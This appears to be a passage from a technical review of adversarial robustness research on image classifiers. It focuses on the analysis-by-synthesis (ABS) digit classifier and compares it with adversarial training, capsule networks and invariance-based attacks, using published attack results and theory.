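Schott and colleagues compared ABS and Binary ABS with four other models. The ordinary network is a convolutional neural network (CNN), and the Binary CNN is the same design with every pixel rounded to black or white in both training and testing. The Madry model comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which used PGD to generate the training images. The fourth is the nearest-neighbour classifier. The table gives the median distance and the accuracy at the fixed limit for each of the three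 distance measures, with all attacks combined.

| Model | L2 median | Accuracy at L2 1.5 | L-infinity median | Accuracy at L-infinity 0.3 | L0 median | Accuracy at L0 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 1.1 | 8% | 0.08 | 0% | 9 | 19% |
| Binary CNN | 0.9 | 3% | 0.34 | 64% | 11 | 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.5 | 53% | 0.19 | 22% | 10 | 34% |
| Madry model | 1.4 | 35% | 0.34 | 88% | 4 | 0% |
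| Binary ABS | 1.3 | 39% | 0.44 | 77% | 36 | 82% |
| ABS | 2.3 | 80% | 0.23 | 8% | 22 | 78% |

ABS is clearly the most robust model in L2, but in L-infinity it is less robust than a CNN that rounds its input. Binary ABS has the largest medians in L-infinity and L0, but its L2 median is smaller than nearest neighbour's. The claim that analysis by synthesis gives the best robustness for all three distances is therefore true only if the two versions are counted together.

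The comparison with nearest neighbour is the most informative one for ABS, because both models classify by pixel distance. If pixel distance alone explained ABS's robustness, the two should have similar median perturbation sizes. The L2 median for ABS is about 50% larger and its L0 median more than twice as large, so the decoders also contribute to its robustness. A plausible reason is that nearest neighbour relies on a single training image. One oddly shaped 9 in the training set is enough to make it classify a nearby 4 as a 9, whereas a decoder with an eight-number code may never learn to produce that shape.

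Much of the success in L-infinity comes from rounding. The Binary CNN reaches the same median as the Madry model, 0.34, without any adversarial training. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) had already noted that an ordinary CNN with rounded inputs was about as robust as the Madry model, and attributed this to the digits being nearly black and white. Binary ABS raises the median by another 0.10. The median can't go much higher, because an attacker who may change each pixel by 0.5 can turn any digit into a uniform grey square.

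The L2 medians deserve the most trust because the search for small perturbations was strongest there. Schott and colleagues ran eight types of L2 attack on ABS, including Latent Descent and the Boundary Attack. For L0 they ran only two, the Pointwise Attack and salt-and-pepper noise. For L-infinity they used transfer attacks and estimated gradients on the ABS models, but no attack that relies only on the model's decisions.

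### The effect of a fixed limit

The Madry model is more accurate than Binary ABS under perturbations up to the L-infinity limit of 0.3 (88% against 77%), but its median adversarial perturbation is smaller. That median is 0.34, so an attacker allowed 0.35 would fool the Madry model on more than half of the images, while Binary ABS would still classify more than half correctly.

The limit of 0.3 suits the Madry model because the model was trained on perturbations of this size. It was not trained to resist larger ones, and its accuracy drops steeply just beyond 0.3. Schott and colleagues call its lead an artefact of the limit. No particular brightness change marks the point where people start to see another digit, so a ranking that reverses between 0.3 and 0.35 is a poor guide to which model is more human-like. A fixed limit does make sense for security, where the question may be what an attacker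 can do with perturbations up to a known size.

A median describes only the image in the middle of the ranking, so two models with the same median could differ greatly on the easiest quarter of the images. Schott and colleagues also plotted accuracy against perturbation size for every model, which avoids relying on a single number.

### When gradients hide the boundary

The Madry model also shows that evaluations using gradient-based attacks can greatly overestimate robustness. Its developers reported a median L2 perturbation of more than 5, which is equivalent to turning 100 black pixels of an MNIST image mid-grey. The Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced the median to 1.4, only slightly above the 1.1 for an ordinary CNN.

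The network's gradients had stopped pointing towards the boundary, a problem known as gradient masking, which made it look robust to L2 changes when it was not. For example, if a model rounds a pixel at 0.5, raising that pixel from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 0.2 to 0.3 doesn't change the scores. The gradient is zero all the way to 0.5, where the answer may suddenly change. An attack that follows the gradient therefore can't detect the boundary, but one that starts on the far side and works back will find it. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, inspected the first layer of networks trained against L-infinity attacks and found filters that act as thresholds of this kind.

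A weak attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. On the Madry model, DeepFool with ordinary gradients gave a median L2 distance of 9.0, the basic iterative method gave 4.8, and the Pointwise Attack gave 1.9, even though it isn't designed to minimise L2. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) later found the same pattern on an L-infinity-trained MNIST model from the same public challenge. With L2 changes of up to 2, the model's accuracy was 53.6% under the best competing attack and 3.2% under the paper's own gradient-free attack.

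Gradient masking was common at the time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on it. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

### Could ABS be hiding its boundary too?

ABS finds its codes by searching, so it has no ordinary gradient. It may therefore look stronger than it is, for the same reason as the Madry model. Schott and colleagues concede that this "might give the model an unfair advantage", but note that they ran a range of attacks, including one built specifically for ABS, and released the trained model for others to test.

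The results for each attack give some support to this reply. On ABS, the median L2 distance was 2.4 for DeepFool with estimated gradients, 2.6 for the Boundary Attack and 2.7 for Latent Descent. These attacks search in very different ways, yet their medians differ by only about an eighth. On the Madry model, results from different attacks differed several-fold. All three attacks on ABS could still have missed a closer boundary, but their similar results make a gap as large as the Madry model's less likely.

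For plain ABS, the gradient is also less hidden than the objection suggests. The cost for each digit is the lowest value that the search can find over all codes. By Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, the gradient of such a minimum is the gradient with the best code held fixed. An attacker doesn't need to work out how the code would shift as the image changes. For a 4 under attack, the quantity to increase is the cost for 4 minus the cost for 9, and its gradient is

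$$\nabla_x\big[\text{cost}_4(x)-\text{cost}_9(x)\big]=2\,\big[G_9(z_9)-G_4(z_4)\big]$$

where the two codes are the best ones for the current image. The direction is again from the 4 towards the 9, as with fixed reference images, and an attacker with the trained model can compute it from two drawings.

The formula also points to a weakness in Latent Descent, which moves from the image towards the drawing of the 9 and so removes every detail of the image that neither drawing reproduces, such as a stray blot. Removing these details makes the change larger without necessarily making the image more like a 9, which may be why DeepFool with estimated gradients did better.

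Danskin's theorem applies only if the search has found the best code, and the gradient can still jump when a quite different code becomes the best. Even a correct gradient at one image doesn't guarantee that following it leads to the nearest part of the boundary. The objection still fully applies to Binary ABS, because rounding makes its scores flat. On that model, the Boundary Attack reached a median perturbation of 6.0, whereas DeepFool with estimated gradients reached 1.4. If Schott and colleagues had relied on the Boundary Attack, which worked so well against the Madry model, they would have overestimated the L2 robustness of Binary ABS by more than a factor of four.

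### Later attacks on ABS and its relatives

Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020) published the most direct follow-up, *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*. They treated the search for a code as a sequence of gradient steps and calculated how changing the image would change the final code. Following all the steps would be too slow, so they first found the best code, moved five steps back from it and retraced only those steps. Their attack starts from both the original image and an image produced by the generative model, and keeps the smaller change.

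In Chen and colleagues' tests on ABS, this attack found an average L2 change of 4.85, compared with 6.16 for an attack based on Latent Descent. Their pixels run from −1 to 1, so on a 0-to-1 scale these figures are about 2.4 and 3.1. They still aren't directly comparable with Schott and colleagues' median of 2.3, because Chen and colleagues trained their own networks on 32-by-32-pixel images and used only 3s and 5s. An attacker usually needs a larger change when there is only one wrong digit to aim for instead of nine.

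The proportional improvement is more useful. The new attack's changes were about 21% smaller than those of the Latent Descent version. If the same were true of the original ten-digit model, Latent Descent's median of 2.7 would fall to about 2.1. This rough estimate is only slightly below the 2.3 that Schott and colleagues got by combining attacks, and well above the 1.5 for nearest neighbour. Despite the word "breaking" in their title, Chen and colleagues concluded that ABS remained about as robust as adversarial training.

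They also found that longer codes made ABS easier to fool. With 32 numbers in the code instead of eight, the average change needed to fool it fell from 4.85 to 3.90 on their scale. The autoencoder for 3s could reconstruct a 5 well with a long code but not with a short one, so improving the generative model can make this type of classifier worse. Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by ruling out unusual codes, but saw no significant gain.

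A related generative classifier, by Li and co-workers, did much worse. Like ABS, it builds on variational autoencoders. It gives each digit a score made up of four terms, including how well a decoder reproduces the image and how well a second decoder predicts the label. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) designed attacks for each of thirteen published defences, including this one, and all thirteen proved weaker than their makers had reported.

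Tramèr and colleagues found that only the label term differed much between digits. Ordinary projected gradient descent on that term alone cut accuracy on MNIST to below 5%, with L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. The classifier also drew its codes at random and misclassified unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier made a mistake. The earlier evaluation had used standard attacks on the combined score and missed these weaknesses.

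Tramèr and colleagues didn't attack ABS. They leave it as an exercise for readers to determine whether their methods carry over to it, although Wieland Brendel, one of the makers of ABS, was among the lead authors. The successful attack probably doesn't transfer directly, because ABS has no label term and uses no encoder at test time. Simpler attacks had already reduced plain ABS to 8% accuracy at an L-infinity limit of 0.3, so a cleverly designed attack could lower that result only slightly, but it could still overturn the L2 result.

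Attack methods have improved too. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) describes an attack that takes the same route as the Boundary Attack but uses gradients. It starts far from the original image and moves closer along the boundary, where the gradient is most likely to be informative. In almost all the cases tested, it found smaller changes than the best existing attacks, with fewer queries to the model. It would be a natural choice for re-testing ABS, using the closed formula for the gradient.

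Nobody appears to have published such a test on the original ten-digit model. Part of the reason may be that ABS was hard to extend. A preliminary version reached only 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) noted that ABS needs a separate autoencoder and a separate search for every class, and that the rounding in Binary ABS works only for greyscale images. More recent research has moved to other generative classifiers. A Berkeley thesis, *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, reports that they are more robust than discriminative classifiers. *Your Classifier Can Do More* describes joint energy-based models, which classify and generate with a single network, as still far less robust than adversarially trained networks. Neither result changes the figures for ABS, whose L2 median of 2.3 is still an upper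 bound and has had much less scrutiny than the Madry model's 1.4.

### Resisting several distances at once

An attacker isn't limited to one distance measure, so a robust model should resist attacks under all of them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that this is sometimes impossible. Their proof uses the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixels. In their artificial task, each example has one feature that strongly indicates the class and many that each indicate it weakly. Relying on the strong feature protects a classifier against tiny changes to every feature but not against one large change to the strong one, while adding up the weak features does the reverse. Every possible classifier has an average error of at least 50% over the two kinds of attack, so none does better than always giving the same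 answer.

This need not be true of MNIST, but training against several kinds of attack proved difficult. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together. It seemed to resist all three, but gradient-free attacks cut its accuracy to 52%. The network had learned to withstand L-infinity changes but only masked its gradients against L1 and L2 attacks.

Maini and colleagues did somewhat better by choosing the most damaging kind of step at every stage of the training attack. Their network kept an accuracy of 58.4% against an attacker who could pick, for each image, an L-infinity change of up to 0.3, an L2 change of up to 2 or an L1 change of up to 10. They give 39% for Binary ABS and 8% for ABS. These two figures are upper limits, because each is the model's weakest result on a single distance in the earlier table, and a model can't do better against a choice of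 attacks than against the worst one alone.

The comparison is uneven, mostly in favour of ABS. Maini and colleagues copied the ABS figures from Schott and colleagues, who had allowed L2 changes of only 1.5. Maini and colleagues restarted most of their own attacks ten times from random points, and found that restarts made gradient-free attacks much more successful. They say that Schott and colleagues used no restarts, although the L0 results for the Pointwise Attack are labelled "10x", which suggests ten runs.

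The L2 column matters more for ABS, which was strongest by that measure. With changes of up to 2, Maini and colleagues' network scored 67.9%, and one that they trained only against L2 attacks scored 69.2%. ABS scored 80% at 1.5 and 50% at 2.3, so its accuracy at 2 must lie between those figures. An ordinary convolutional network, with suitable training and no synthesis, had therefore become about as hard to fool with L2 attacks as ABS. Any special claim that ABS sees digits as people do now has to rest on what the perturbations look like rather than on their size.

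### Ordinary damage to digits

Attacks look for the worst change of a given size. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, instead tested ABS on changes not chosen to fool a model. They corrupted the MNIST test digits in 15 ways, including blur, fog, rotation and superimposed lines, at severities meant to keep the digits readable. They checked readability by inspecting the images themselves and did not collect labels from other people.

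ABS averaged 82.5%, compared with 91.2% for an ordinary CNN and 80.1% for a network trained by Madry's method. These averages include the undamaged digits as a sixteenth condition. The results for individual kinds of damage vary much more.

| Damage | CNN | Adversarially trained CNN | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 97.3% | 44.6% | 98.1% |
| Impulse noise | 95.2% | 57.5% | 97.1% |
| Zigzag line | 91.8% | 70.1% | 96.2% |
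| Shifted position | 56.3% | 53.8% | 50.2% |
| Fog | 91.7% | 65.2% | 52.1% |
| Inverted stripe | 91.5% | 62.5% | 24.4% |

Pixel distance can account for much of this pattern. Brightening every pixel by the same amount increases the distance between the image and each of the ten drawings by similar amounts, so the best match usually stays the best. A zigzag line over an empty part of the image has the same effect, because no decoder can draw it. The inverted stripe is a vertical band down the middle of the image where black and white are swapped. Inside the band, the drawing that best matched the original digit is now among the worst matches, and ABS cannot detect the inversion. Fog is uneven, so it can increase some distances more than others.

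Stripe and fog account for most of the gap between ABS and the CNN. On the other 13 kinds of damage, ABS averages 88.0% accuracy and the CNN 90.5%. Still, the damaged digits were meant to be easy for people to read, and Mu and Gilmer note that people could easily read most of the images the CNN got wrong. A model that recognised digits as people do should not misread three-quarters of them when a stripe is added. ABS was harder to fool than the CNN with L2 and L0 attacks, but on ordinary damage its answers agreed with people's less often than the CNN's did.

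## What the perturbed digits look like

The evidence that ABS's boundary images look ambiguous to people is a set of pictures. Schott and colleagues picked one test digit at random from each of the ten classes, took the smallest L2 perturbation any attack had found for each model, and printed the results side by side.

The changes that fool the ordinary CNN and the Binary CNN are almost invisible. Those that fool the Madry model are easy to see but make little sense as parts of a digit. Some of the nearest-neighbour images blend two digits. The changes that fool ABS and Binary ABS are also clearly visible, and Schott and colleagues judged that they often make sense as steps towards another digit, and that they leave the image close to the point where a person would see that digit instead.

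It is hard to tell how often this happens. The abstract describes "most" adversarial examples as moving strongly towards the human boundary. The list of contributions describes "many" as carrying meaning, the caption uses "often", and the results section has no qualifier. None of them gives a count. Even a count of ten images would not have settled much. If seven looked ambiguous, the 95% confidence interval for the share among all digits would run from about 35% to 93%.

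### Small, medium and large perturbations

The appendix has more pictures, with a separate set for each of the three distances. For each model, Schott and colleagues divided the minimal perturbations into four groups by size and drew images at random from each group.

Choosing images at random stops researchers from printing only their best cases. But a few random images might all come from the upper half of the range of perturbation sizes, where the attack had to change the digit most and an added stroke is easiest to see. Dividing the images into quarters by perturbation size and sampling from each ensures that the smallest perturbations appear too. ABS is most likely to fail the ambiguity test on these, because a 4 that has barely changed probably still looks like a 4.

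The groups are separate for each model, so the smallest quarter for the CNN contains much smaller changes than the smallest quarter for ABS. The pictures therefore show the full range of perturbation sizes for each model, but they aren't matched by size across models.

### Visible changes and meaningful changes

A larger change is easier to see, whatever it depicts. If closing the top of a 4 takes a stroke of 25 pixels, an attacker limited to an L2 change of 1.1, the median for the CNN, could brighten each of those pixels by only 0.22, which would look like a faint smudge. With 2.3, the median for ABS, each pixel could go up by 0.46, which is nearly mid-grey. Even if the CNN's perturbations pointed straight at a 9, a reader might not notice. The CNN still fails the ambiguity test, since its images plainly show the original digit, but we can't tell from the pictures whether its perturbations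 have any meaningful direction.

Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The Madry model, nearest neighbour and Binary ABS have nearly the same median L2 distance (1.4, 1.5 and 1.3), yet Schott and colleagues describe their images quite differently. If those descriptions are right, changes of about the same size differ in content. This is probably the best evidence in the pictures that ABS's perturbations are of a different kind, and it also counts in favour of nearest neighbour, which blends digits without synthesising anything.

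The perturbed digits for Binary ABS are harder to interpret because the model rounds each pixel to black or white. An L2 change of 1.3 can turn about seven black pixels mid-grey, which the model then rounds to white. A person looking at the image may therefore see only a faint trace of a stroke that is solid in the rounded version.

The larger problem is that Schott and colleagues judged the images themselves, and they report no other observers, ratings or blinding. They knew which model each image came from, and they could know which digit it started as and how the model now classified it. Someone who has been told that a 4 has become a 9 can often find a 9 in a few stray marks. Distinguishing an ambiguous digit from a legible one with stray marks requires answers from people who don't have this information and are free to name a third digit or none.

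### Growing a digit from noise

Schott and colleagues' other pictures come from the test that used unrecognisable images made from noise. The CNN and the Madry model reached 90% confidence on such images, but ABS did not. The printed examples are all for the label 1.

Much of this result follows from how ABS computes its confidence. The median test digit gets a confidence of 90%, so an image grown from noise can reach 90% only if one decoder's output fits it about as well as a decoder's output fits a typical test digit. The gradient of ABS's score for 1s points from the image towards the best-fitting output of the decoder for 1s. Following it therefore leads to something that decoder can produce, which must look like a 1 if the decoder produces only 1s.

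The search could also have failed because ABS's confidence stays flat at 10% for random noise, which gives the search no direction. Maximizing the score itself instead of the confidence would avoid this. A 1 is little more than a single stroke, so it would also be useful to run the same test for an 8 or a 5, whose decoders have more ways to draw something that isn't a digit.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, ran nearly the same test on 18 networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. They also started from noise and stopped at 90% confidence. Almost all the resulting images still looked like noise, except for a few from the most robust networks. One network that kept 60% accuracy under attack produced a recognisable dog and horse, and one that kept 71% produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer. A network that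 kept 43% produced nothing recognisable in any of the ten classes.

They explain this by how many images a network accepts. They collected images that a network confidently put in one class and estimated the number of independent directions in which those images vary. Real photographs of one class vary in about 10 directions by this measure. For a standard network the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, so the network accepts images in almost every part of image space. For the most robust networks it was still about 250. The recognisable animals all came from classes with estimates between 80 and about 310.

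The 90% threshold is harder for the robust networks to reach, because they are typically only 60% to 70% confident about real photographs they classify correctly, while standard networks are often at least 95% confident. An image that reaches 90% on a robust network therefore has to be more extreme than a normal photograph. Even so, the strongest adversarial training seems to move networks some way towards what ABS achieved on the much simpler MNIST digits.

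### Adversarial training has a similar effect

Models that don't synthesise anything can also have meaningful perturbations, so such perturbations aren't a reliable sign of synthesis. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found them in adversarially trained networks, including ones for MNIST. They started from a test image and used projected gradient descent to find the image with the highest loss within a fixed distance. The result looked like a noisy version of the original for standard networks, but for adversarially trained networks it could often pass for a member of another class. The allowed distance was the same for every model, so perturbation size can't explain the difference.

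These perturbations were larger than minimal. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues allowed an L2 change of 4, compared with 1.5 in training. A change of 4 is enough to turn 16 pixels from black to white, and they acknowledge that changes this large can alter what an image actually shows. On CIFAR-10 they allowed 4.7, about 15 times the training limit. The pictures therefore show where following a model's gradient eventually leads, rather than the point at which its answer first changes.

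This helps to reconcile the pictures from Tsipras and colleagues with the results of Schott and colleagues, who found that the Madry model's smallest perturbations made little sense. Because of gradient masking in that model, following the gradient may lead to a convincing picture of another digit even though a much closer part of the decision boundary lies in a meaningless direction. Convincing pictures therefore don't rule out gradient masking, though Tsipras and colleagues took theirs as further evidence that adversarial training need not hide a network's gradients. The ambiguity test depends only on the nearest boundary, so large perturbations can make a model look more human-like than it is.

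Tsipras and colleagues also faded each original image into its perturbed version and got smooth, plausible transitions between classes, which had mostly required generative models before. The network must switch its answer somewhere along each transition. The pictures don't show whether people switch at the same place, which is what the ambiguity test measures.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, showed that adversarial training isn't necessary either. They used randomised smoothing, which averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of the image, and altered photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, to raise the score for a target class. With the same L2 limit of 40 for each model, the altered images resembled the target class for the smoothed network and an adversarially trained one, but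 not for a standard network. Spread evenly over a photograph of the usual size, a change of that size would shift every colour value by about a tenth of the brightness range.

Researchers call this property perceptually aligned gradients, meaning that following a model's gradient towards a class makes the image look more like that class to people. Kaur and colleagues found that the property varies in strength. The attack tended to produce a single coherent object when smoothing was heavy, but scattered parts of the object across the picture when it was light. Even the better images often lacked overall coherence. For example, one image of a solar dish showed several overlapping dishes.

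Tsipras and colleagues note a similar, earlier result with digits. Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez penalized the gradients of digit and character classifiers during training, and adversarial images for these classifiers resembled the target class.

### How closely alignment follows robustness

Aligned gradients are linked to robustness but don't guarantee it. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) describes networks that were trained against only very small perturbations and had aligned gradients without being very robust. A meaningful-looking perturbation therefore doesn't show that a model is hard to fool. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained networks directly to have aligned gradients and found that this made them significantly more robust.

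Most of this work, including that of Schott and colleagues, relies on researchers judging the images by eye. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) is an exception. It reports the correlation between the size of the gradient at each pixel and the edges in a photograph, which was about +0.56 for robust networks and −0.45 for a standard one. Anyone can repeat this measurement without looking at a picture. However, a gradient that follows the edges of a 4 doesn't necessarily point towards a 9, so the measurement can't replace the ambiguity test.

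Recent studies have found the same pattern in other settings. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes face-recognition networks whose gradients, after adversarial training, trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) compares networks that scientists use to predict brain activity. Perturbations from robust versions of these networks were interpretable and transferred to other models. Some of the networks needed a much smaller change to produce the intended response, and the resulting images were "not perceptually informative", the same difficulty as with the almost invisible changes to the CNN's digits.

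Engineers now consider this property reliable enough to use. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks to find meaningful changes that would alter a classifier's answer. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses an adversarially trained classifier to steer an image generator towards a chosen class.

That second paper also cites a reason to be cautious about gradient pictures: Srinivas and Fleuret showed that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily while its accuracy and loss stay the same. For example, adding the same function of the image to all ten raw scores changes the gradient of every score but not the softmax probabilities. Kaur and colleagues made their pictures by raising the target's raw score, which they found gave more convincing images than using the usual loss. Pictures made this way may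 partly reflect something that has no effect on the classifier's answers. Minimal perturbations don't have this problem, because they depend only on the answers.

### Why a classifier might learn to draw

There are several explanations for aligned gradients, and all of them make robust classifiers look more like ABS. The simplest concerns 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output cannot change by more than the L2 size of the change to the input. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), when such networks are trained with a suitable loss, their gradient points towards the closest real example of another class. For ABS, the corresponding direction runs from the drawing of the 4 to the drawing of the 9. Although the two models have very different designs, an attack on either one moves the image towards a plausible member of the other class.

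*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) attributes the effect to the fact that realistic images fill only a tiny part of image space. If a classifier ignores changes that make an image less realistic, its gradient can only point towards other realistic images. The gradients of robust classifiers also resemble the directions that diffusion models compute to generate images by gradually removing noise.

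Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, make the connection to generative models explicit. They treat the negative of a network's raw score for class *y* as an energy, *E*(*x*, *y*), and define

$$p(x,y)=\frac{e^{-E(x,y)}}{Z}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Any classifier defines a generative model in this way, though usually a bad one. In a standard network, the energy around a real photograph is high and changes sharply, so moving towards lower energy leads away from realistic images. An adversarial attack finds nearby images with high energy, and training on them lowers that energy. After many rounds, the region around real photographs is low and flat, which is also what training a generative model of this type aims for.

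Zhu and colleagues tested this by replacing the attacks with random noise, which also finds high-energy images but less efficiently. They trained three CIFAR-10 classifiers, each with a different strength of noise, and had each one generate images. Cars, birds and ships were recognisable with the strongest noise, the shape of a ship was visible with medium noise, and objects were hard to make out with weak noise. Yet the three classifiers were almost equally accurate on normal photographs.

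On this account, a network can learn something about what each class looks like while training only to tell classes apart. If "generative" is defined by the information a model captures, a robust classifier is already partly generative. This weakens the case that generating candidate digits at test time is what makes ABS's perturbations look meaningful. ABS and these networks both give similar images similar scores and capture some information about what realistic images look like. ABS may capture more of that information, but each research group chose and judged its own pictures, so they can't show how much more.

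### Attacks that must also fool a reconstruction

Capsule networks are a closer comparison to ABS because they also reconstruct the digit. A capsule is a group of neurons that outputs a list of numbers. The network has one final capsule for each class, and that capsule's numbers describe how the object appears in the image. A second network then reconstructs the image from the winning capsule's numbers alone. A capsule network can use this reconstruction to check a class it has already chosen, whereas ABS chooses the class by how well its reconstructions fit the image.

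Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, turned this check into a detector. It flags an image as adversarial if the L2 distance between the image and its redrawing is larger than for 95% of normal images. They then designed an attack that tries to change the model's answer while keeping this distance small. When they used it to get photographs of house numbers classified as 0s, several of the altered images looked like 0s. On FashionMNIST, with trousers as the target, only the images that fooled the capsule network resembled trousers. They chose these examples at random from the successful attacks. But the attack took 100 steps of 0.01 with no tighter limit on the total change, so in principle it could change any pixel from black to white and alter the whole image.

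*Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) repeated the test on house numbers, with changes limited to about 0.1 per pixel. Many of the images that fooled both the capsule network and its detector still resembled the target digit, which rarely happened with convolutional networks. The researchers again judged random examples by eye.

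The attack favors this resemblance because it rewards images that match a drawing of the target class. Qin and colleagues used the same kind of attack on convolutional networks with a similar redrawing network attached, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. The capsule network was also harder to attack. On MNIST, the attack made the network output the chosen wrong digit without being detected for 34% of images, compared with 68% for the convolutional network with the most similar design.

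Qin and colleagues also compared how often attacks succeeded for each pair of classes on FashionMNIST. A model that relies on the same features as people should mistake a shirt for a T-shirt more readily than a bag for a sweater. For the capsule network, the success rate varied greatly between pairs and was higher for classes that look alike. The convolutional networks showed no such pattern. Researchers could easily make the same comparison for ABS by counting which digit the model assigns after each minimal perturbation. They would not have to judge each picture, but they would still have to decide which digits look alike.

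Ordinary projected gradient descent made the capsule network misclassify 99% of the MNIST digits, but the detector flagged essentially all of these images because the redrawings didn't match them. The capsule classifier's decision boundary therefore passes close to images that don't resemble the class it assigns, even as measured by its own redrawing network. ABS has no separate classifier to fool in this way, because it classifies a digit by how well the drawing fits.

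## Small changes that turn one digit into another for people

A human-like classifier has to pass both the ambiguity test and the reverse test. The ambiguity test checks whether people are about to change their answer on images where a model is about to change its own. The reverse test checks whether the model has changed its answer on images where people have changed theirs.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested several digit classifiers, including ABS and Binary ABS, on images changed slightly so that people saw a different digit. ABS and Binary ABS both agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

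### Two ways to disagree with people

Let *O*(*x*) be the label that people give an image, with the symbol ⊥ for images they can't read as any digit. Start from a digit *x* that the model *f* and people label correctly, and let *x*\* be an altered version within some distance ε. Tramèr and colleagues call *x*\* a sensitivity adversarial example if

$$f(x^*)\neq f(x),\qquad \lVert x^*-x\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

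This is the familiar kind. The definition doesn't mention people, because it assumes that any change smaller than ε leaves their reading alone. An invariance adversarial example is the opposite case:

$$f(x^*)=f(x),\qquad O(x^*)\neq O(x),\qquad O(x^*)\neq\bot,\qquad \lVert x^*-x\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

People now read a different digit, but the model still gives the original label. The third condition excludes changes that only make the digit unreadable. The limit on distance excludes the trivial attack of replacing a 3 with an ordinary 8 that the model misclassifies as a 3.

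*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), a workshop version of the same research, uses an artificial task to show that testing for one kind of error can completely miss the other. The task is to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The classifier measures each point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates, and it still gets nearly 100% of ordinary test points right.

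An attacker can take a point on the outer sphere and shift some of its length into the coordinates the classifier ignores. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the classifier computes a shorter length and labels it "inner", which is a sensitivity error. The attacker can also take a point on the inner sphere and add length in the ignored coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere. The classifier still labels it "inner", which is an invariance error. Each attack works from only one sphere, so someone who tried only sensitivity attacks on inner points would conclude that the classifier was perfect.

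### Why a fixed radius cannot work

Tramèr and colleagues argue that accuracy under changes up to a fixed size cannot rule out both kinds of error when distance and human judgement disagree. They define the size of the smallest change that gives people a different digit as

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\lVert\Delta\rVert : O(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

where *y* is the original label. Suppose that closing the top of a particular 4 takes 8 pixels, so ε\* is 8 in L0. Someone could also scatter 15 white specks in the corners, and people would still read a 4. The larger change leaves the digit alone and the smaller one alters it.

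A model that keeps its answer for all changes of up to 7 pixels may still misread the digit with specks, because the specks are outside that limit. Raising the limit to 15 covers the specks, but then the model must call the closed digit a 4, although people read it as a 9. No single limit guarantees the right answer on both images. A classifier that matched people exactly would be right on both, but it would not count as robust at 15 pixels because its answer changes at 8.

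One remedy would be a better distance, by which every image of a 4 is closer to this 4 than any image of another digit is. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as recognizing the digits. Anyone who had it could classify every readable image correctly by storing one example of each digit and copying the label of the nearest one. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides the distance, which is 0 if two images get the same label and 1 if they don't.

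The argument doesn't show that ABS must fail. Its training doesn't require it to give the same answer everywhere within a fixed radius of an image, and the radius within which its answer is guaranteed not to change differs from image to image. ABS also compares an image with drawings fitted to it, so it relies less on the distance measure than it would if it compared the image with one stored 4. Experiments are needed to tell whether its boundary is close enough to people's.

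### Making a new digit from an old one

Tramèr and colleagues wanted the smallest changes that would make people see a different digit. For the L0 version, they took a test digit and the training images of all the other digits. They rotated the training images by up to 20 degrees, shifted them by up to 6 pixels, slanted them by up to 20% and resized them by up to 50%, then kept the version that differed from the test digit in the fewest pixels.

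In one example, the test digit is an 8 and the closest match is a 3. Many of the pixels that differ between the two images are irrelevant to which digit each one shows. The algorithm therefore groups the pixels that differ by more than half the brightness range into clusters, and applies every subset of the clusters to the 8. Three clusters give eight candidates. Some still look like an 8, and others include changes that aren't needed to make it a 3.

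The algorithm uses a generative network to score how plausible each candidate is as an image of the new digit, so it can choose between candidates without asking a person each time. Using these scores halved the number of changed pixels on average. The successful images had a median of 25 changed pixels, about the size of a short stroke.

The L-infinity version is simpler. It picks a target digit that suits the original, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1, and moves every pixel by at most 0.3 or 0.4 towards an aligned example of the target. One of the researchers also edited 50 random digits by hand, using a program that enforced the limit on each pixel.

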